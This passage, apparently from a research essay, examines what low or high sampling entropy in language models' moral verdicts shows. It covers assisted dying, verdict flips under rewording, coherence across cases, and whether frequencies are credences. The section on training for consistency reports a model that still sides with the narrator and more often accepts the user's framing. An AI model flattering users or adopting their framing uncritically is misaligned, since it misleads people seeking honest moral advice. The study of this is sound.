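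Dropout at a rate of 10% brought 24 of the 32 models closer to people's average preferences. Kwon and colleagues estimated how much each of nine features, such as age and the number of people, affects whom a model spares, and measured the distance between these estimates and the corresponding ones for people. The distance fell from 0.70 to 0.55 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 1.81 to 1.30 for Qwen3 1.7B.

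Noise can shorten the distance between a model's preferences and people's without improving the model's judgement. If people favour the young by 0.5 and a model favours the old by 0.5, the distance is 1. Noise that halves the model's preference cuts the distance to 0.75, although the model still favours the old. Shrinking preferences in this way can't account for all the gains, because Qwen3 8B's preference reversed, from tending to save fewer people to tending to save more.

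Kwon and colleagues also compared Qwen3 1.7B, the model that gained most, with the choices of three people on 100 questions. Dropout reduced the mean squared error from 0.369 to 0.263, but always answering 50% would give an error of at most 0.25 with choices coded as 0 and 1.

Added noise should count as improving the uncertainty estimate only if it increases the spread of answers more on questions that divide people than on questions that don't. A researcher can check this by applying the same noise to easy cases. If the model's answers start to vary as much on torture as on assisted dying, the noise has made the model less reliable without making the score more informative. Kwon and colleagues report that alignment got worse on some features, including age and species, and they think models should ideally learn moral uncertainty from training data instead of having it injected when they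 run.

### Forecasting which verdicts will change

Predictability is the easiest target to test because the outcome is observable. A researcher can measure the entropy, reword the question and see whether the verdict changes.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested the score on 200 of their Reddit stories. They drew 15 verdicts per story from each model at a temperature of 0.4, used the first as the reference, and computed the normalised entropy of the other 14. They then counted how many of 11 rewritten versions of each story produced a verdict different from the reference.

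The first run serves as the reference for counting flips, so the entropy calculation leaves it out. Suppose a model blames the narrator in that run by chance but blames no one in the other 14. Most rewritten versions will then count as flips. If the entropy included the first run, the same chance verdict would raise it too, and the two measures would correlate only because they shared that run.

With the split, the correlation between entropy and the flip rate ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3. Entropy therefore accounts for about 5% to 24% of the variance in flip rates. The abstract gives a higher range, 0.37 to 0.71, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. One guess is that the higher figures are left over from an analysis without the split.

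GPT-4.1's lower correlation may partly reflect how rarely its verdicts varied. When nearly every story has an entropy of zero, entropy can do little to explain differences in flip rates. A higher temperature would spread the entropies out and might make them better predictors of flip rates.

In the fitted curves, the flip rate is 15–25% at a normalised entropy of 0.05 and 35–55% at 0.4. With 14 runs and five verdict categories, one verdict that differs from the rest gives an entropy of 0.16, and a 9–5 split gives about 0.4. So even when a model's verdicts were practically unanimous across runs, roughly one rewriting in five changed the verdict. These rates look high compared with the overall 12.4% for the full set of stories. Some of the extra flips probably come from using a single run as the reference, whereas the main analysis used the most common verdict from three runs.

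A change in verdict isn't always a mistake. Six of the 11 versions add a persuasive remark, such as "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way", that might change a sensible judge's verdict. A stricter test would use only rewordings that shouldn't affect the verdict.

A test of the score should also compare entropy with predictors that take less compute. One is the verdict, because verdicts that blamed no one flipped about six times as often as verdicts that blamed the other party. Another is the model's written reasoning. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva searched the reasoning of three models for signs that the model had re-examined its conclusion. When a model showed these signs under all three sets of instructions, its verdicts agreed across the three sets 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when it never showed them. The correlation was −0.27, about as strong as the entropy result for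 GPT-4.1, though the two results come from different models and different kinds of change.

Entropy passes this test modestly. It can help a hospital choose which questions to examine first, but unanimous answers on one of the eight forms wouldn't justify skipping the others.

### The reversed model

If a model passes all three tests, a second model that reverses every one of its verdicts, so that "permissible" becomes "wrong" and vice versa, also passes. The two models have the same entropy on every question, so their entropies are equally low on easy cases and match human disagreement equally well. Their verdicts also flip under the same rewordings. A model that approves of torture every time can therefore pass all three tests.

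Comparing the direction of the reversed model's verdicts with people's would show only that the model disagrees with most people. That disagreement is good evidence of error on torture but poor evidence of error on assisted dying. The example is a simple case of Tomov and colleagues' impossibility proof.

Real models can fail in a similar but less dramatic way. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), training more than halved how often a model's verdicts changed with the order of the options, but the model still sided with whoever told the story about as often as before.

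### What to report

To interpret the entropy of a model's answers to a moral question, readers need to know the model's settings, including easily overlooked ones such as reasoning mode. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* found that turning on reasoning mode changed the majority verdict on 1% of scenarios for Claude and Gemini, 6% for GPT-5.5 and 9% for Qwen3.5. Each majority came from only three samples, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

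The date is also worth recording because providers can update a model. Huang resent the same prompts days or weeks later. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer 98.8% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so 85.6% of the time. Luna's average stance across the dilemmas hardly moved, so its answers probably differed because of sampling noise rather than a model update.

A report on the assisted-dying question could look like this, with invented figures:

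- Target: how predictable the verdict is across phrasings, not whether it is correct
- Model: exact version, dates of the runs, reasoning mode off
- Wordings: eight forms with equal weights, printed in full
- Temperature: 1, with top-p at 1, and repeated at 0.3 and 0.7
- Sample size: 20 per form, 160 in total
- Grouping: by verdict, transcribed by a second model, with a person checking 40 answers
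- Non-verdicts: 8 of 160, one in each form
- Verdicts: 140 "permissible" and 12 "wrong", with all 12 from the same form
- Entropy without non-verdicts: 0.276 nats, of which 0.082 is within wordings and 0.194 between them
- 95% limits for the share of "wrong": 38–84% in the odd form, and up to 15% in each of the others

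## What a low-entropy moral verdict shows

Suppose a researcher asks a model twenty times whether it is wrong for a doctor to help a dying patient end her life, and the model answers that it is wrong every time, so the entropy is zero. Its answers may reflect strong reasons against helping, but a model whose answers don't depend on reasons at all could produce the same twenty verdicts. The researcher therefore has to find out where the agreement comes from.

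### Six explanations and their checks

| Why all twenty agree | Check | Result that supports this explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The model tracks strong reasons | Change one morally relevant fact at a time | The verdict changes when the reasons do, and only then |
| Training taught it a fixed response to the topic | Ask the version from before that training | The earlier version's verdicts vary |
| Its training text mostly takes one side | Ask the earlier version, then try an unfamiliar case with the same moral structure | The earlier version is unanimous too, but verdicts on the unfamiliar case vary |
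| The prompt leads it | Use the eight balanced forms | Some forms produce other verdicts |
| The temperature is low | Resample at temperature 1 with top-p at 1 | Other verdicts appear |
| The grouping is coarse | Regroup by strength and conditions | The single cluster breaks up |

Regrouping comes first because it uses the same twenty answers. Suppose nine call helping wrong in all circumstances, seven wrong where the law forbids it, and four wrong but excusable. The entropy over these three verdicts is 1.05 nats, close to the maximum of 1.10, so the answers seemed unanimous only because of how they were coded. The researcher can then run the eight forms at a temperature of 1 to check the prompt and the temperature together. If other verdicts appear, changing only the prompt or only the temperature can show which was responsible.

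If the verdict survives all this, the next thing to check is the model's training. Developers first train a base model only to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) compared base and tuned models on factual questions. All the samples fell into one cluster on 1.0% of questions with the base version of Qwen3-14B and on 28.5% with the tuned version. The rate was much lower for other tuned models, at 5.5% for Llama 3.2 3B and 1.0% for Mistral 7B. In one model family, Liu could measure the rate at each stage of training. It was 0.0% for the base model, 1.5% after training on example answers and 4.0% after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

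Part of the difference may be stylistic. Liu clustered answers by overlapping words, and base models tend to ramble, so two answers with the same content can land in different clusters. On a moral question it is better to compare verdicts, for instance by having both versions complete the sentence "Helping her would be". If the base version is unavailable, since developers of closed models seldom release it, a researcher can instead describe the act without its usual vocabulary and see whether the verdict changes. A change would suggest that the response is tied to those words.

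If the base model is also unanimous, the agreement probably comes from its training text. It may still reflect good reasons. Most writers condemn torture because the reasons against it are strong, and people also learn much of their morality by hearing one side repeated.

The test for reasons is the most demanding. Suppose most of the twenty answers warn that the patient's family may be pressuring her. The researcher then adds that she has no family and that two independent doctors have found no sign of pressure. If the model still warns about her family, or replaces each reason with a new one as the researcher removes it, the stated reasons probably don't produce the verdict. An unchanged verdict alone doesn't show this, because the duty not to kill could be enough to support it. But then the verdict should change if the doctor instead switches off a ventilator at the patient's request,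 which most accounts don't count as killing.

Few researchers have tested whether a language model's moral verdicts rest on the justifications it gives. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. In 33 of them, the models had to justify their verdicts, but none of the 69 examined this question. Studying the models' internals hasn't settled it yet either. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) uses matched pairs of texts to separate moral content, normative judgement and cue words in 14 models. Some of the neurons that seemed to respond to morality turned out to respond more to the subject matter of the moral texts than to the moral standard.

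### Training a model into consistency

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet of Google DeepMind started from the idea that a model that argues better will also judge better. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, they trained a model on its own opinion of its arguments:

1. Extract dilemmas from four classic novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Moby-Dick*, and write the two competing duties in formal logic.
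2. Use a logic solver to keep the dilemmas in which a person can fulfil either duty but not both. Of 185 candidates, 156 passed.
3. Have the model, a small version of Google's Gemma 4, write eight answers to each dilemma from the standpoint of an assigned theory, such as utilitarianism or care ethics.
4. Have the same model compare all 28 pairs of answers, in both orders, and pick the better argument. A preference that changes with the order counts as a tie.
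5. Adjust the model so that it produces more answers like the winners, with a penalty for length.

In the answers, "must" and "should" became more common, and "because" and "though" became rarer. The researchers then tested the model on ambiguous MoralChoice dilemmas, 1,391 everyday advice posts and 709 fables. The last column of the table gives results for the untrained model with four chosen examples in its prompt.

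| | Before training | After training | Untrained, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Indirect replies to advice posts | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Siding with the narrator | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Accepting the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Picking the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | not tested |

The model became much more consistent across option orders, but none of the measures of judgement improved significantly and two got worse. The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts will take its premises from the easiest source, which is usually the user's account. They haven't tested this explanation, but it fits what happened when the prompt included examples. The verdicts became even more stable under reordering, and the model accepted the user's framing far more often.

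This is a counterexample to the idea that making a model more consistent must make it a better moral judge. It doesn't show that consistency and good judgement are unrelated in general. The researchers trained only one size of model, and trained each configuration only once. Two variants of the training, one with invented dilemmas and one that also adjusted the model's hidden reasoning, improved consistency by a similar amount, and again the model sided with the narrator no less often.

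The measures of judgement also have weaknesses. Picking the moral of a fable mainly tests whether the model understands the story, and accepting a user's framing is only a fault if the framing is wrong. The model being tested scored its own replies for framing and flagged 5.2% of the untrained model's replies, while a larger Gemma model flagged 54.3% of them. The larger model also found an increase after training, of 4.3 percentage points (95% interval 1.5 to 7.0), so the increase is more trustworthy than the rates themselves.

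Siding with the narrator is better understood as another kind of inconsistency. If two people describe the same quarrel to the model and it blames the other person each time, its verdicts contradict each other. Training therefore halved one kind of inconsistency, left another almost unchanged, and made a third worse. When the trained model compared arguments written by people, its preference changed with the order of the arguments in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training. So even a large gain in stability under reordering is weak evidence about stability elsewhere.

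### Coherence across similar cases

A model can also be inconsistent across different cases. Suppose it answers two questions twenty times each. Every answer to the first is that a nurse may not lie to a patient's daughter, because lying is always wrong. Every answer to the second is that a man may lie to his mother, who has dementia, about his father's death. The entropy is zero for both questions, and resampling each one separately will never reveal the conflict between them. Resolving it requires either a relevant difference between the cases or a less absolute principle.

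Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, looked for conflicts of this kind within a single ethical school. They wrote four scenarios, including one about a mother with dementia who asks every morning where her dead husband is. Each scenario had three prompts in the spirit of deontology, which judges acts by rules and duties, three in the spirit of utilitarianism, which judges them by consequences, and three in the spirit of virtue ethics, which judges them by the character they show. Three small open models answered each prompt once. Gemini and human annotators translated the answers into modal logic, which has symbols for "obligatory" and "permissible", and the researchers looked for contradictions between the three answers in each set.

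The abstract reports contradiction rates of up to 78%. That figure is for the deontological prompts about the mother with dementia, where 7 of 9 pairs conflicted. Across the whole study, the tables show conflicts in 19 of 108 pairs, or 18%. The rates were 25% for deontology, 19% for utilitarianism and 8% for virtue ethics. (The paper gives averages of 22% for utilitarianism and about 14% for virtue ethics, which don't match the individual entries in its tables.)

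Even 18% may be too high, because the prompts in a set aren't equivalent. One deontological prompt describes lying to the mother as a violation of the duty to tell the truth and ends with "Is this morally correct?" Another describes telling her the truth as putting a rule above the duty to protect her, and ends with the same question. The two prompts are about opposite choices and stress different duties. Some of the contradictions are also doubtful. In one example, the first answer is that the morality of the choice depends on motives and consequences, and the second is that it depends on weighing honesty against harm, but a sensible person could hold both views.

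Other conflicts look more serious. In a scenario about an employee who has repeatedly broken company rules, dismissal may be the only right option if the company values strict rules, according to one answer. According to another, exploring alternatives first is obligatory whatever the company values.

The study is too small to give a reliable rate, and with one answer per prompt it can't separate incoherence between cases from chance variation in answers to the same prompt. Its question is still a good one, but a better test would keep the final question fixed, draw 20 samples for each case and use only cases that the chosen principle clearly treats alike. Virtue ethics may produce fewer contradictions simply because a principle like "Do what a kind person would do" settles far fewer cases than "Never lie to a patient" does.

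### Why consistency is still worth having

If a verdict and its denial can't both be right, inconsistency guarantees some error. When a model calls an act wrong in 12 of 20 samples and permissible in the other 8, at least 8 of the answers are mistaken, whichever verdict is correct. This is one of the few conclusions about error that a researcher can draw without an answer key. If the model gives the same verdict in all 20 samples, every answer could be right.

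Predictability also has value of its own. Bonagiri and colleagues quote the philosophers Campbell and Kumar, who warn that without a concern for consistency, "one's moral responses would be unpredictable and one's character unreliable." Snoswell and colleagues argue that people who disagree about ethics can still work with an adviser if they can tell how it will respond to different reasons. A consistent mistake is also easier to find, because a hospital ethics committee that reviews one answer has in effect reviewed the rest.

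But a coherent view can be wrong. A strict Kantian who never lies and a strict utilitarian who lies whenever it does more good may both be perfectly coherent, yet they give opposite verdicts on the mother with dementia. If those verdicts are incompatible, at least one of them is mistaken. Becoming less consistent can also be an improvement. If training gradually corrects a model that gives the wrong verdict in 20 of 20 samples, its samples will disagree along the way. At 14 wrong verdicts and 6 right ones, the model has higher entropy than before and gives better advice.

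Snoswell and colleagues count consistency as one of four marks of a reasonable agent. Such an agent also reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, can give adequate reasons for them, and makes only reasonable mistakes. Twenty matching verdicts on a single case are direct evidence only of consistency on that case. Of the 69 papers in the survey, 28 measured consistency, but only 10 assessed whether the verdicts were within reasonable bounds.

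### Is the frequency a degree of belief?

Keeling and Street give several reasons for caution about treating the same verdict in twenty out of twenty samples as near-certainty on the model's part. A model's credences, if it has any, should come from its weights, but how often it gives each verdict also depends on the user's temperature and top-p settings. They suggest setting both to 1, which is the usual temperature in training, but even then there is no known link between these frequencies and credences.

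A model may give "Yes" a token probability of 70% and "probably" 12%, and there is no obvious way to combine these into one degree of confidence. Sampling has the same problem. If all twenty sampled answers are "probably wrong", the frequency of "wrong" is 100%, although every answer expresses doubt.

The frequency of people's answers doesn't usually reveal their credences either. Someone who is 60% sure that an act is wrong will say "wrong" every time they have to give a single verdict. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) make the same point formally in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, where an agent that wants to be right as often as possible always gives the answer it considers most probable. They call the assumption that frequencies equal credences "sampling faithfulness" and note that research on self-consistency usually relies on it implicitly.

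The researchers also found a way to test whether agreement among samples behaves like a coherent model's confidence. Some factual questions take two steps, such as naming the country where a film's director was born. Answering the whole question correctly requires getting the second step right, so a coherent model can't be more confident about the whole question than about the second step once it has the director's name. Measured by agreement among 16 samples, the confidence of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model broke this rule on 31% of questions. Either the model's beliefs are incoherent or the sample frequencies don't reflect them. Some violations are probably due to chance, since two frequencies from 16 samples can easily come out in the wrong order when the true values are close. The researchers also sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which Keeling and Street would count as a distortion.

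A moral version of this test would need no answer key. "It is always wrong to lie to a patient's family" implies that it is wrong for a nurse to lie to a patient's daughter. If a model affirms the general claim in 20 of 20 samples and the specific one in 12 of 20, those frequencies can't both be the credences of a coherent believer.

The best defence of model credences depends on how well they predict behaviour, not on frequencies. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, assume that a system has a belief if attributing that belief to it predicts its behaviour well enough. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked for 16 outputs, including stated probabilities, decisions and bets. They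 tested whether a single number per case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could predict outputs they had held back.

For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of outputs correctly about 80–95% of the time, and the number inferred from some kinds of question also predicted answers to other kinds. Weaker models did much worse. Two other papers have similar findings. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger and more capable models update their credences more closely in line with probability theory. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models' measured beliefs are rarely exactly coherent, but that modest adjustments would usually make them so.

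This is good evidence that talk of beliefs can be useful for capable models, at least on questions with a factual answer. It also counts against reading those beliefs off from frequencies. In Smolin and Wilder's model, the log-odds of a decision are a straight-line function of the log-odds of the belief. If the decision changes at a belief of 50%, this simplifies to

odds of answering "wrong" = (odds that it is wrong)^β,

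where β measures how sharply the model's choices respond to its belief. The table shows the expected frequency of "wrong".

| Belief that the act is wrong | β = 1 | β = 3 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 55% | 65% | 88% |
| 0.60 | 60% | 77% | 98% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 99.9% | almost 100% |

How often a model gives a verdict equals its belief in that verdict only when β is 1. Smolin and Wilder found that stronger models come closer to a sharp threshold, which corresponds to a large β. This resembles the saturation that Huang found. With β at 10, a model that is only 60% sure would give the same verdict in all twenty samples about 71% of the time.

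Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each line of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities came from differences between the lines of reasoning. Twenty samples with reasoning may therefore be more like twenty separate deliberations, each with its own degree of belief, and the share that end in "wrong" would not measure the degree of belief reached in any one of them.

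For the strongest models, a single stated probability contained more than 90% of the predictive information in all the other outputs combined, so it makes sense to ask for a probability as well as count verdicts. We don't know whether this works for ethics, because every case in the experiment had a factual answer. A researcher could ask a model how confident it is that helping the patient is wrong, what its verdict is, and how much extra suffering would justify helping. If one number predicted all three answers across many cases, that would be some evidence that the model has a moral credence, but not that the credence is justified.

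### What the verdict would have to be right about

How strongly the twenty verdicts count as evidence depends partly on what makes a moral verdict correct, if anything does. For a moral realist, there is a fact about whether the doctor may help, and the verdicts are evidence to the extent that their agreement depends on that fact. Suppose models like this one unanimously say "wrong" about 80% of acts that are wrong and 20% of acts that are not. The agreement then multiplies the odds that the act is wrong by four, which would move an undecided person from 50% to 80%. But if training taught the model to condemn assisted dying whatever the truth, the agreement should leave the odds unchanged. Checking for rival explanations therefore helps to establish how strong the evidence is, though the two rates remain a matter of judgement.

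A relativist holds that "wrong" means something like "contrary to the standards of a particular society". The verdict could then be true for a patient in one country and false for a patient in another. If the model gives the same twenty answers to users in both countries, its low entropy is a warning sign. Surveys could supply a kind of answer key if the relevant standards are the ones people actually hold, but only indirect evidence if they are the ones people would hold after careful reflection. On a more individual version of the view, the relevant attitudes might be the patient's own, and a model that answers without information about them has little basis for its verdict.

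Expressivists think that calling an act wrong expresses disapproval of it instead of describing it. On this view, a count of twenty out of twenty shows how regularly the model produces words of disapproval. Whether the model actually disapproves is at least as uncertain as whether it has credences. The count also doesn't measure the strength of disapproval, since twenty mild objections and twenty furious ones have the same entropy. Expressivists can still criticise a verdict, for example because it rests on a false belief about how often patients change their minds. They can also object to inconsistency, because an adviser that expresses approval on Monday and disapproval on Tuesday gives the patient no guidance.

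Snoswell and colleagues avoid choosing between such theories. They argue that, outside extreme cases, developers have no access to a moral ground truth, and that reasonable people can disagree on most complex moral problems. By their standard, a unanimous "wrong" is acceptable if it falls within the range of reasonable views and the model can defend it. A realist can accept this standard for a public adviser while believing that one side is right. But Snoswell and colleagues also want models that users can steer towards different reasonable outlooks. If the patient explains that she puts her own autonomy first, and the model's twenty answers take no account of this, the unanimity is a defect even if the verdict is reasonable.

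### When the entropy is high

A ten–ten split is also ambiguous, because it may come from doubt, from noise, or from the question having more than one acceptable answer. Noise is the easiest to detect, because it also shows up on easy cases and under trivial changes such as swapping the options. If the split comes from doubt about a missing fact, the answers might converge once the prompt supplies it, for example by stating that the patient has asked repeatedly and is of sound mind. If the answers stay split after the researcher has fully specified the case, and the reasons on each side hold up when the facts change, it becomes more plausible that more than one answer is acceptable, though not to someone who is sure that the question has one right answer.
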